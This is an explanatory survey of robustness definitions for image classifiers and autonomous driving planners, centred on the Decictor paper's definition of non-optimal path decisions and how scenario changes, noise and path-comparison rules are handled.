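# Robustness definitions for autonomous driving planners: from classifier labels to driven paths

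## Robustness of a classifier and the output of a driving planner

In machine learning, a model is robust if its output stays stable when its input changes a little. Most definitions of robustness are for classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as the type of traffic sign in a photograph. A self-driving car also needs a planner, which chooses where the car goes next. A planner's output is a path through space, usually with timing, and two paths can differ greatly, slightly, or in a way that doesn't affect anyone on the road. The 2024 paper that introduced the testing method Decictor defined robustness for path-planning decisions, and work on learned planners and provable bounds followed in 2025 and 2026. Much of this work reuses parts of the classifier definitions.

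### Local robustness and adversarial distance

A very small change to an input can change the label a classifier assigns. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu (2020) shows a traffic-sign photograph for which changing one pixel switched a network's output from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, even if no attacker produced it. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately crafted inputs, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain or a shift in brightness. The definitions below cover every change up to a certain size, whatever its origin.

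Let x be an input written as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and let F(x) be the label that the classifier gives it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, state local robustness as follows: F is ε-locally-robust at x if, for every input x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The inputs within ε of x form a "norm ball" around x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L₀ counts the coordinates that differ, L₂ is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Brightening 100 pixels of a grey image by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of 100 in L₀, 1.0 in L₂ and 0.1 in L∞. Carlini and Wagner recommend none of the three over the others,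 since no metric perfectly matches what looks similar to a person.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, require every input in the ball to receive the correct label, whereas Leino and colleagues require only the label that the model gives at x. The two conditions differ when the model misclassifies x. If it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball, it is robust at x under Leino and colleagues' condition but not under Kwiatkowska and Zhang's. The choice of condition matters more for a planner, because a traffic scene rarely has one correct path to compare against.

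*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out two drawbacks of the local definition. First, a check at one input does not necessarily carry over to unchecked inputs. Second, someone must choose the size of the ball for each input, because the model should tolerate large changes deep inside the region of one label, but a tiny tolerance may be acceptable near the border between two labels.

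Measuring how far away the nearest failure lies removes the need to pick a size. The adversarial distance at x is the size of the smallest change r that alters the label:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to F(x + r) ≠ F(x)

Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, average this quantity over inputs x drawn from the data distribution μ, which gives one number for the whole classifier:

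ρ(F) = E[Δ(x)], x ~ μ

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call Δ(x) the maximal safe radius, and define it as the radius of the largest ball around x in which the label stays constant. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) calls it the adversarial distance and argues that it is more informative than the usual benchmark figure, the share of inputs still classified correctly under every change up to a fixed budget. In the paper's example, one classifier fails at every test input after a change just below the budget, and another fails at every test input after a tiny change. Both score 0% on the benchmark, although the first has a much larger mean adversarial distance.

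Neither quantity is very useful without a second requirement. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, so Papernot and colleagues ask for accuracy as well as stability. Similarly, a planner that always outputs "stop" is perfectly stable but never reaches its destination.

### A worked example

For example, a model with two inputs might compute f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and return label A when f is positive and label B when f is negative. The boundary is the line where f equals zero. For a linear model of this kind, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L₂ adversarial distance as |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights. Here w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5.

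At the point P = (4, 2), f is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the distance to the boundary is 10 / 5 = 2. The shortest change is perpendicular to the boundary and is given by r = −(10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). It leads to (2.8, 0.4), where f is zero, and any further step in that direction produces label B. The model is therefore ε-locally-robust at P for every ε below 2. The distance depends on the norm. In L∞ it is 10 / (3 + 4) ≈ 1.43, with both coordinates decreasing by that amount. In L₀ it is 1, because lowering x₁ alone to just under 0.67 changes the label.

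At a second point, Q = (2, 1.1), f is only 0.4 and the L₂ distance is 0.08.

With more than two labels, the model computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. The distance to each other label is the gap between the highest score and that label's score, divided by the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. The adversarial distance is the smallest of these distances. A large gap in scores means a large distance only if the gap changes slowly as the input changes.

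Deep networks are not linear, and no such formula exists for them. DeepFool replaces the network near the current point with a linear approximation, steps to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The change it finds is usually small but not guaranteed to be the smallest. On one small network for handwritten digits, DeepFool needed an average change of 0.2 times the image's norm. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder one-step attack, needed 1.0 times the norm on the same network. The figures differ because DeepFool's search came closer to the true distance to the boundary.

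Carlini and Wagner treat attacks and proofs as bounds on the adversarial distance. A successful attack gives an upper bound, the size of the change it found, and a proof that a ball contains no adversarial example gives a lower bound, the ball's radius. They tested defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues' training method, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images, so the low rate had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks. Any search for failures in planners has the same problem, since finding few failures may only mean that the search was weak.

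### Three definitions of global robustness

Local robustness concerns one input. The obvious extension to all inputs requires any two within ε of each other to share a label. Izza and Marques-Silva (2025), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, show that no classifier with continuous inputs can satisfy this if it uses more than one label, because some nearby pairs always lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Three groups have weakened the requirement in different ways, and all three call the result "global".

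Katz and colleagues compare scores instead of labels. Write C(x, ℓ) for the score that the network gives label ℓ. The network is (δ, ε)-globally-robust in a region D if, for all x₁ and x₂ in D and every label ℓ,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| < ε

In the worked example, let f be the score of label A and −f the score of label B. An input change of length δ moves either score by at most 5δ. With δ = 0.2 that is at most 1, so the model is globally robust in this sense, over the whole plane, for any ε above 1. Yet Q = (2, 1.1) receives label A, and its neighbour (2, 0.9), only 0.2 away, receives label B. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small difference in a classifier's scores is little reassurance if the label changes. This objection is much weaker when the output is itself a quantity, such as a steering angle or a position.

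Checking the property takes a lot of computation because neither input is fixed and the verification program has to handle two copies of the network at once. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes and global robustness for networks with a few dozen. They suggested a compromise that fixes one input and bounds the change in scores around it, and tried it on a prototype network for aircraft collision avoidance. At five arbitrary inputs, with δ = 0.018, the network was robust at three of them for ε = 0.01, at four for ε = 0.02 and at all five for ε = 0.03. The result depended on how much change in the output the testers were ready to accept, and testers have to make the same choice for every planner whose output is continuous.

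Leino and colleagues still compare labels, but add an output ⊥ that rejects inputs near a boundary. Their definition requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label unless at least one is rejected. To build such a model, they give each score yᵢ a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ, an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of change in the input. If j is the label with the highest score, the model computes yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every rival i and returns ⊥ when any of these values exceeds yⱼ. This covers the worst case, in which the highest score falls and every rival rises as fast as their constants allow. In the worked example, rejecting everything within 0.1 of the line makes the model globally robust for ε = 0.2. Q and its neighbour both fall in the rejected strip, and P keeps its label.

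A model that rejects every input also meets the definition, so Leino and colleagues report the share of test inputs for which the label is both correct and certified. On handwritten digits they reached 63% at an L₂ radius of 1.58. A certificate can be wrong if the constants used to compute it are wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that Leino and colleagues' method for computing the constants is not guaranteed to be sound, so it could return a limit that is too low, and substitutes a verified computation after training.

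Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define global robustness as the average of the maximum safe radius over a test set T:

(1/|T|) × Σ Δ(x), for x in T

For a test set consisting of P and Q, the result is (2 + 0.08) / 2 = 1.04, even though Q lies only 0.08 from the boundary. Ruan and colleagues use the L₀ norm. They prove that exact computation is NP-hard, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks, and they compute lower and upper bounds that tighten the longer the program runs. Their quantity estimates, from a finite sample, the average that Papernot and colleagues defined. It gives no assurance about inputs outside the test set. "Mean adversarial distance" describes it better than "global robustness", which is clearer as a name for properties of all close pairs.

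### What a planner takes in and puts out

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages of a modular driving system. Perception detects and classifies objects in the sensor data and estimates the positions and velocities of other road users. Prediction forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. Planning computes a safe and comfortable trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Because perception represents the scene as a list of objects, a tester can alter a modular planner's input directly, for example by moving a parked vehicle half a metre, without changing the sensor data.

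End-to-end systems learn the whole mapping from sensor data to driving output. In the narrow sense, the term means a network that turns a camera image into a steering command. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use it for any system whose learned parts serve a final driving objective, and many current systems of this kind still contain recognisable stages for detection, mapping and prediction. Industry has also moved towards end-to-end systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the entire stack from camera input to vehicle commands with a single network. In an end-to-end system, the planner is the output stage. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) observes that engineers can trace a failure to one module far more easily in a modular system. When an end-to-end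 model swerves after a small change to the scene, testing only its inputs and outputs cannot show whether it missed an object or planned badly.

The navigation instruction is also part of the input. Guan and colleagues point out that the same camera view can require going straight, turning left or turning right, depending on the route. A robustness test has to hold the instruction fixed, or it will count path changes that correctly follow a new instruction as instability.

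How much of a classifier's robustness definition applies to a planner depends on the form of the planner's output. Some networks output steering and throttle values, and the car's path results only from a long sequence of them. Others output waypoints, a short list of future positions. Nearly any change to the input shifts waypoints by a few millimetres, so the condition F(x) = F(x′) would fail almost everywhere, and the definition needs a tolerance instead. Guan and colleagues also list planners that output a probability distribution over trajectories. If the system draws its plan at random from that distribution, two plans can differ even when the input is the same.

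The planner most like a classifier is a candidate-scoring planner. It computes a score s(x, τ) for each trajectory τ in a fixed set and returns the trajectory with the highest score. *Perception in Plan* (2025) describes an earlier planner with a vocabulary of about 4,000 trajectories. Each trajectory acts as a label, and every formula above applies unchanged, including the rule that divides a score gap by the difference in weights. The score margin is the gap between the chosen trajectory's score and a rival's. However, equality of labels is a poor test here because, with thousands of candidates, two neighbours may differ by only the width of a hand. Switching between them changes the label but nothing a passenger would notice. A switch between other candidates may send the car round the opposite side of an obstacle.

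A planner's decision, path and trajectory are different things. If a delivery van blocks part of the lane, the decision is the discrete choice between passing it on the left and stopping behind it. The path is the sequence of positions the car follows, without timing. A trajectory adds the timing, so a car that passes the van without stopping and one that pauses beside it for two seconds can follow the same path but different trajectories. Two paths that pass the van at distances of 1.0 and 1.3 metres are different paths but reflect the same decision. The planner runs repeatedly as the car moves. The planned path is what it outputs at one moment, and the driven path is what the car traces over the whole run. At ten plans per second, a twenty-second manoeuvre involves two hundred planned paths, and the car may follow only the first part of each.

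### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers test planners in open loop or closed loop. In open loop, they give the planner a recorded scene and compare its plan with a reference, commonly the trajectory that a human driver took, without carrying out the plan. In closed loop, usually in a simulator, the car acts on each plan, so each action changes the planner's later inputs. A controller turns each trajectory into commands. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) notes that inconsistency between successive trajectories can destabilise those commands even when each trajectory looks reasonable by itself.

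Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat. Guan and colleagues warn that the usual open-loop measure, the distance between planned and recorded positions, often fails to capture collisions, broken traffic rules and the planner's ability to recover from its own mistakes. Recovery matters because a car that drifts from the expert's course may enter situations that are rare in its training data, where further errors accumulate. An open-loop robustness test therefore cannot show whether a one-off change in a single plan would fade as the car replans or grow into a different manoeuvre.

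*DriveE2E* (2025) classifies tests by who controls the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In open-loop tests, the other road users' movements and the car's observations both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop test, algorithms steer the other vehicles and the simulator generates the observations. The DriveE2E benchmark is also closed-loop and simulates the observations, but its other vehicles replay recorded movements and so do not react to the car. If a changed plan ends in a collision in this benchmark, part of the cause may be that a replayed vehicle did not slow down when a real driver would have.

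### The parts of a robustness definition

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, offer a template that fits most of the local definitions in the literature. Given an input x, a model fails at x if some altered input x* meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of allowed inputs.
2. Distance: x* lies within α of x, by a chosen measure of difference.
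3. Target behaviour: the change from x to x* alters the model's behaviour by at least β.

The model is robust at x when no such x* exists. Two search problems follow from the template. One minimises α to find the closest input that alters the behaviour, which gives the adversarial distance. The other fixes α and maximises β to find the worst behaviour within that distance. Dreossi and colleagues show that the 2013 formulation by Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in images, is of the first kind. It requires that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, that the L₂ size of the change not exceed α, and that the altered image receive a label chosen by the attacker.

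The template can also be used without labels or pixels. For the scene with the van, admissibility could mean that the van can be moved along the kerb but can't overlap another vehicle. The distance could be the number of metres between its old and new positions. The target behaviour could be a switch from passing to stopping, or a planned path that ends more than β metres from the original one. Admissibility restricts the possible changes much more here than in image classification, where almost any array of brightness values counts as an image. If the van moves far enough to close the gap, the planner should stop, and a definition that counts this as a failure penalises good driving.

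The template's target behaviour combines a reference output with a rule for comparing outputs, which are separate choices for a planner. The template is also local, as Dreossi and colleagues state, so the user must also specify the range of inputs over which the property should hold, bringing the total to five parts.

| Part | Image classifier | Driving planner |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | Any pixel values between 0 and 1 | Sensor noise, or other vehicles and obstacles that move, appear or behave differently |
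| Size of the change | L₀, L₂ or L∞ norm | Pixel norm, metres, speed, or number of altered objects |
| Reference output | The model's own label at x, or the correct label | The original plan, the driven path in the unchanged scene, or a best path |
| Comparison of outputs | Same label or not; difference in scores | Distance between paths, same decision or not, or a safety violation |
| Range of inputs | One image, a test set, or all close pairs | One scene, a set of scenes, or all close pairs in a region |

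## The robustness definition for path-planning decisions and the scene changes it allows

In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) apply the classifier definition to the path a whole driving system takes through a traffic scene. They ask whether a car that has found the best path keeps to it after a change that should make no difference. In one example, two small obstacles stand on the lane boundaries. The car could pass between them with more than 0.5 metres to spare, but the system chooses a worse path. The car hits nothing and breaks no traffic rule, so a safety test would not detect the problem.

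### Definition 1 beside the classifier definition

A scenario s has two parts. One is the task, a start position and a destination. The other is the set of participants, which in the experiments are traffic cones and other vehicles. The car under test does not count as a participant. Under Definition 1 of the paper, the system is robust at s if, for every scenario s′,

‖s − s′‖_δ = True ⇒ ε(τ(s), τ(s′)) = True

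The formula has the same shape as the local definition of Leino and colleagues, and its symbols correspond one by one:

| Classifier | Driving system | Meaning for driving |
|---|---|---|
| x | s | The seed scenario, in which the car takes the best path |
| x′ | s′ | A scenario with the same task and changed participants |
| ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | ‖s − s′‖_δ = True | The change leaves the original path open and still best |
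| F(x) | τ(s) | The path the car drives in s |
| F(x) = F(x′) | ε(τ(s), τ(s′)) = True | The consistency check accepts the two paths as equivalent |

The letter ε is a radius in the classifier column, but in the driving column it names the consistency check, which measures how much of the map the two paths share.

τ(s) is the driven path, the list of positions the car's centre passes through in a closed-loop run. The simulator also records heading, speed and acceleration, but τ(s) excludes them. A car that follows the old path but stops twice on the way therefore satisfies the definition. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only inefficient paths, and that jerky or uneven driving would need another check.

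The choice between the correct label and the model's own label makes no difference here, because people check by hand that the path in each seed scenario is optimal before the test begins. However, Cheng and colleagues give no formula for "optimal", such as a cost function for ranking paths, so the judgement about the seed scenario has to carry over to every changed scenario.

Taken literally, Definition 1 would probably count a violation whenever the car crashes or fails to reach its destination in s′, because its path would differ from the original. Cheng and colleagues exclude these cases because existing safety tests already find them. Their method looks only for non-optimal decision scenarios, in which the car completes its task safely but leaves the original path even though that path is still the best one.

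### Three obstacles to a direct translation

The classifier definition has to be changed for path planning, for three reasons that Cheng and colleagues give. The most serious is the lack of an oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is right. Safety tests have simple oracles, such as whether the car collided or ran out of time, but no equally simple rule identifies the best path in a new scene. Image testers avoid this problem by keeping the noise so low that the original label should still apply. Small changes aren't enough in traffic, because moving one vehicle by a metre can close the only gap. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow only "non-invasive" changes, which should leave the original path open and still the best, and use that path as the right answer for the changed scene.

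*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) addresses the same gap for agents that plan tasks in an environment. It gives every plan an explicit cost, although the lowest-cost plan remains unknown. It then tests plans with metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, removing obstacles from an agent's path should not increase the number of steps in its plan. If it does, the new plan cannot be the best one, because the old plan would still have worked. Definition 1 is a relation of the same kind, and an earlier version of the Decictor paper used the term. But Definition 1 has no cost, so it counts a switch to a different, equally good path as a failure.

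Attacks on image classifiers commonly follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels moves the scores fastest. A traffic scenario has no gradient at many points because a cone, for example, is either present or absent. Changes to a scenario also have to obey physical limits, so a vehicle can't jump sideways between two moments, and obstacles have to stay within realistic bounds. Cheng and colleagues search by running each changed scenario in a simulator and keeping the promising ones.

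The remaining obstacle is comparing outputs, since two driven paths, like two lists of waypoints, are almost never exactly equal. Definition 1 leaves this comparison to the consistency check, which must tolerate small deviations but reject a different manoeuvre.

### A condition without a radius

The expression inside the double bars in Definition 1 is either true or false, so it doesn't measure the size of a change, even though the bars look like a norm. The maximum safe radius of Ruan and colleagues depends on a distance that a tester can increase until a failure appears. Definition 1 has no such distance, so it yields neither an adversarial distance nor an average over many scenarios like the one in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*.

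This loses information about how fragile a system is. Suppose that in the same seed scenario, one system leaves its path when a single cone appears beside the lane, and another does so only when there are five. Both violate Definition 1, which does not distinguish between them. A tester could measure the size of a change by counting the added participants, much as the L₀ norm counts changed pixels. The smallest number that alters the path would then be an adversarial distance. Decictor instead searches for changes that make the paths before and after the change as different as possible.

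Cheng and colleagues describe the allowed changes as minor and insignificant, but the condition only requires them to be minor in their effect on the original path. A whole queue of vehicles in the next lane can satisfy the condition if none of them interferes with the car, while a single cone standing 20 centimetres inside the strip the car needs violates it.

### One seed scenario at a time

Definition 1 covers all changes s′ but holds s fixed, so it is a local property, although the works Cheng and colleagues cite as its basis include Leino and colleagues' paper on globally robust networks and Ruan and colleagues' on global robustness evaluation. Decictor changes scenarios repeatedly, so a later scenario may be many steps from the original seed, but it compares every new path with the path in the seed scenario. A violation therefore always concerns that seed, and a result for a left turn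 at one junction does not extend to another.

Extending the property to all scenarios would also be hard in practice, because someone has to confirm the best path in each seed scenario. The experiments use six seed scenarios.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed another way of covering more than one input. They were concerned with networks that interpret camera images, for which they considered global robustness intractable to verify. Their alternative is to include the simulator in the property. If g turns a list of settings s into an image and f is the network, the property takes the form

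for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

where S is the set of all settings and Φ is the requirement. The settings contain the number and positions of pedestrians, so Φ can refer to them directly, which is impossible if the only input is an array of pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proved a property of this form for a toy driving example.

Definition 1 also describes its inputs as scenario settings and has the same advantage, in that the condition on s′ can depend on where other vehicles are and where they will go. A proof in the style of *CAMUS* covers every setting the simulator accepts, whereas Decictor runs only a sample of scenarios.

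### The system under test

The tested system is Baidu Apollo, an open-source modular driving system. In the experiments, the simulator gives Apollo the true positions and movements of all objects in place of its perception module's output. With this setup, known as perfect perception, any departure from the best path comes from a stage after perception, not from an overlooked or misplaced cone.

The result can still reflect errors outside the planner. In one case Cheng and colleagues describe, the prediction module treated a slowly starting vehicle as stationary, and Apollo gave up a lane change that was still possible. The planning module may have responded reasonably to a wrong forecast.

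The classifier definitions mostly concern a single neural network, and several methods built on them need access to its weights or gradients. Apollo as a whole is not a single neural network, and Definition 1 requires only the driven path. The definition therefore also applies to an end-to-end system, although adding a cone would then change the camera image too.

### How Decictor builds a non-invasive change

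To construct a change, Decictor starts from the record of a run that contains the position of every participant at regular time steps. Let Δt be the length of one step. Adding a vehicle then works as follows:

1. Pick a starting position where the new vehicle touches nothing, and set its speed to zero.
2. Find the area that the vehicle could reach within Δt, given its position, maximum speed and steering angle. This area is a sector, like a slice of a disc.
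3. Remove from the sector the area that the tested car sweeps in the recorded run during the same Δt.
4. Do the same for every other participant, and keep only the area that all of these calculations leave open.
5. Choose a random point in the remaining area as the vehicle's next position. If nothing remains, abandon the vehicle.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the recording.

Write R(yₜ) for the reachable sector from position yₜ, and Mₚ for the area that participant p sweeps between t and t + Δt. The open area is then

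Rₚ = R(yₜ) \ Mₚ, for each p

R = ∩ Rₚ, over the tested car and all other participants

The backslash means "without", and ∩ means the part that all the areas share. The intersection includes the other participants because a disturbed vehicle could disturb the tested car. For example, if the new vehicle forced a van to brake, the van might block a gap that the car had used.

The second operation removes a participant. Without it, obstacles would accumulate until the car could no longer complete its task. Decictor removes only participants it added earlier, because removing one from the seed scenario could open up a better path and make the reference wrong. The third operation changes an existing participant, in effect replacing it with another.

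### A car at 10 metres per second

A car 5 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, driving at 10 metres per second, covers 20 metres in the 2-second step that Decictor uses. Counting its own length, the car sweeps a strip of 25 by 2.1 metres, or 52.5 square metres. In the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, it has 0.7 metres free on each side.

Suppose the new vehicle is as wide as the car and is in the middle of the next lane, 15 metres ahead. It can travel at most 10 metres in the next 2 seconds, at an angle of up to 30 degrees to either side. Decictor allows a position 9 metres straight ahead of it, because 1.4 metres would remain between the new vehicle and the strip. The new vehicle could also reach a point 5 metres ahead and 2.1 metres closer to the car's lane, at an angle of about 23 degrees. Its centre would then be only 1.4 metres from the car's line. Each vehicle extends 1.05 metres from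 its centre, so the new vehicle would overlap the strip by 0.7 metres, and Decictor excludes that position.

Removing the whole strip of ground that the car crosses during a step also accounts for conflicts between the step's start and end. For example, a vehicle might be waiting in a side road 10 metres ahead of the car, clear of the lane, and 2 seconds later stand across the lane, 10 metres behind the car. A check at only these two moments finds no conflict, although the car would meet the vehicle as it pulled out. Removing the strip prevents this because the vehicle's final position lies on ground that the car crossed during the step.

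The same rule excludes some harmless changes. Decictor rejects a vehicle's position even if the vehicle would enter the lane safely behind the car within the same 2 seconds. With a step of 4 seconds, the excluded strip grows to 45 by 2.1 metres, or 94.5 square metres. Cheng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that longer steps produce more valid changes but fewer failures, because added vehicles interact less with the car.

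A cone never moves, so it must be outside the strip at every step. A cone with a base 0.3 metres wide, centred on the lane boundary, leaves a gap of 0.55 metres to the car's side, which narrowly meets the condition.

### Testing validity by replay

Cheng and colleagues test separately whether the construction works. They replay the car's path from the seed scenario in the changed scenario and check that the car still completes its task. If it doesn't, they discard the changed scenario because they can't reliably tell which path is best in it.

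With the full method, 97.9% of changes were valid. Without the non-invasive constraint, the share fell to 69.2%. A variant that checked the vehicles' positions at each moment but ignored their movement in between reached 77.2%, so most of the gain came from accounting for that movement.

An earlier version of the paper, with four seed scenarios instead of six, reports similar shares of 98.1%, 70.8% and 79.9%. It also breaks them down by manoeuvre. When the car followed its lane, checking single moments was enough, with 98.6% of changes valid. The share was only 71.1% in left turns and 68.9% in U-turns, probably because other vehicles cross the car's path more often at junctions.

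In that earlier version, the full method's search found 46.0 failures on average, compared with 14.5 without the constraint and 28.6 with the check at single moments. Leaving out the removal operation reduced the failures to 27.2, though the share of valid changes stayed almost the same, at 97.9%.

However, a high share of valid changes is easy to reach, because a change can be valid without testing the planner, such as a cone placed far from the road. Some of the methods that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison reached up to 95.5% without the non-invasive constraint. The share is useful mainly for comparing variants of the same search, which put roughly equal emphasis on disturbing the car.

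### Still drivable or still best

Replay shows that the car can still drive the old path. Definition 1 also requires the old path to still be the best one. The two requirements are equivalent under certain conditions.

Suppose each path has a score, and the seed scenario's path has the best score of all the paths the car could drive there. Adding an obstacle can block paths but cannot create new ones, so if the old path is still drivable, it is still the best. Decictor's rule against removing the seed scenario's own participants keeps this argument valid, provided that replacement also leaves them unchanged.

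The argument fails if the obstacles make the old path less desirable without blocking it. For example, the old path might take 20 seconds and a path through the next lane 22. Two cones on the lane boundaries could make a careful driver slow down, so that the old path takes 23 seconds and the next lane becomes the better choice. A replay at the original speed would still succeed, and Decictor would count the lane change as a failure. Longer time steps do not help, because they lengthen the excluded strip without widening it. A sideways margin would help, but it would also exclude some obstacles that reveal failures.

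Timing is another weak point. Decictor calculates the open area from the car's recorded positions, and the added vehicles follow fixed waypoints. If the car slows slightly near an added vehicle, it falls behind the recorded schedule and may reach a place that another vehicle has since entered, which would block the old path.

The path that is best in hindsight may also not have been the clear choice when the car made its decision. In the case of the slowly starting vehicle, Decictor had placed that vehicle far ahead on the car's future path. Replaying the old path succeeded because the vehicle would have moved on by the time the car arrived. But the car could not be certain of that when it chose a new path, and avoiding a vehicle that might stay where it is can be a sound decision. This objection has much less force for static obstacles, since uncertainty about their movements can't justify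 a detour. In another case, Decictor added five static obstacles beside a path that stayed open, and Apollo changed lanes four times to get around them.

Cheng and colleagues had people review the flagged scenarios. The reviewers unanimously judged an average of 38.7 out of 63.9 scenarios (about 61%) to be clearly non-optimal. The others may still contain poor decisions, since one doubtful reviewer was enough to exclude a scenario. In the earlier version, the co-authors did the reviewing and confirmed all 9.0 lane-following scenarios but only 3.9 of 9.4 left-turn scenarios. A flagged scenario, especially one involving a turn, is therefore better treated as a candidate for review than as a proven failure.

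In response to the general objection, the paper says that a guarantee may be impossible. It describes its constraint as conservative and compares it with the norm limit in image attacks, which is also meant to preserve the meaning of the input but isn't proven to do so. Carlini and Wagner, whom the paper cites on this point, leave the search for a good distance measure to future work.

The comparison is fair, but evidence from image classification shows that changes within the usual norm limits can change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits within these limits and asked people to label the results. People chose a different digit for 88% of the images changed by hand within an L∞ distance of 0.4, and for 26% of those changed within 0.3. One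 classifier was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change within 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images changed by hand, because it kept the original label when that label was no longer right.

Definition 1 allows the same error. If a change makes another path better but the car keeps to the old one, the system passes. Decictor's failure counts can therefore include false failures and omit real ones. The human review covers only the flagged scenarios, so it misses cases where the car should have changed its path and did not.

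Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a perfect distance measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If every image were closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one, copying the label of the nearest known image would always give the right answer. Similarly, in planning, applying a rule that admitted exactly the changes that leave the old path best would require recognising the best path in a new scene. Non-invasive changes are used because there is no such rule.

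### Noise on pixels, positions and controls

Other robustness tests avoid the question of which path is best by leaving the scene unchanged. Pixel noise alters the camera image but doesn't move any vehicles, so the best path stays the same. The size of the noise can be measured in one of the usual norms. Decictor's set-up can't be used for such a test because it gives Apollo perfect perception instead of camera images.

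Noise on the perceived objects lies between the two. *CoPEM* (2022) describes a perception error model as a function that takes the true world and returns the perceived one. For each object, the model first determines whether the car detects it, then draws an error for properties such as position. The error is the perceived value minus the true value, so a tester can express a position error in metres. The model can detect objects more often and give them smaller errors when they are close in front of the car than when they are far away. Such a model changes only what the planner receives, while Decictor changes the world itself and assumes error-free perception.

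*PEM* (2023) applied this approach to Apollo, with errors learned from the output of Apollo's perception module on recorded driving data. The model can omit or misplace an object but cannot add a false one, because it calculates errors only for objects that exist. Decictor partly fills this gap by adding cones. A real cone and a falsely detected one at the same spot are the same input to the planner, so a planner that overreacts to the real cone will also overreact to the false detection.

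Noise can also affect the car's data about its own state. *Plan-R1* (2025), which introduces a learned trajectory planner, reports a test that added random errors to the car's past and current states, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 10 metres. The test measured how well the system's traffic model still predicted other vehicles' movements. Prediction errors levelled off once the noise reached 1 metre, because the model also uses the other vehicles' histories and the road map. The test specifies the size of the input change, but the measured output is a forecast of other vehicles, so the result does not show whether the car's own path would stay the same.

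*Shift & Drift* (2026) adds noise after planning, to the way the vehicle responds to commands. Closed-loop driving scores fell by up to 20 to 30 points at high noise. Two of the tested planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, lost roughly 10 points more when the errors built up over several frames than when they were independent from one moment to the next. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. Each disturbance moves the car, so the planner should correct for it rather than repeat its original plan. The benchmark therefore scores the resulting drive and does not compare it with an earlier path.

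## How to tell whether two paths are the same decision

Two paths are almost never exactly equal, so a test needs a rule for when they count as the same decision. Each rule in use ignores some differences, and a planner can pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Thresholds on steering and distance

An early substitute was a tolerance on the steering angle. *DeepTest* (2017) altered camera images, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness, and fed them to three networks that output a steering angle. The strictest rule would demand the same angle before and after. Small variations in steering are safe, however, so this rule would report many false failures, while a very loose rule would miss real ones. The compromise in *DeepTest* is

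(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human-labelled angle for image i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and the tester chooses λ.

This rule gives a less accurate network an easier test. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 25 degrees in either direction. One network had an error of 0.05 and another 0.10. If these errors are in the same units as the outputs, λ = 1 lets the more accurate network deviate by about 5.6 degrees and the other by about 7.9.

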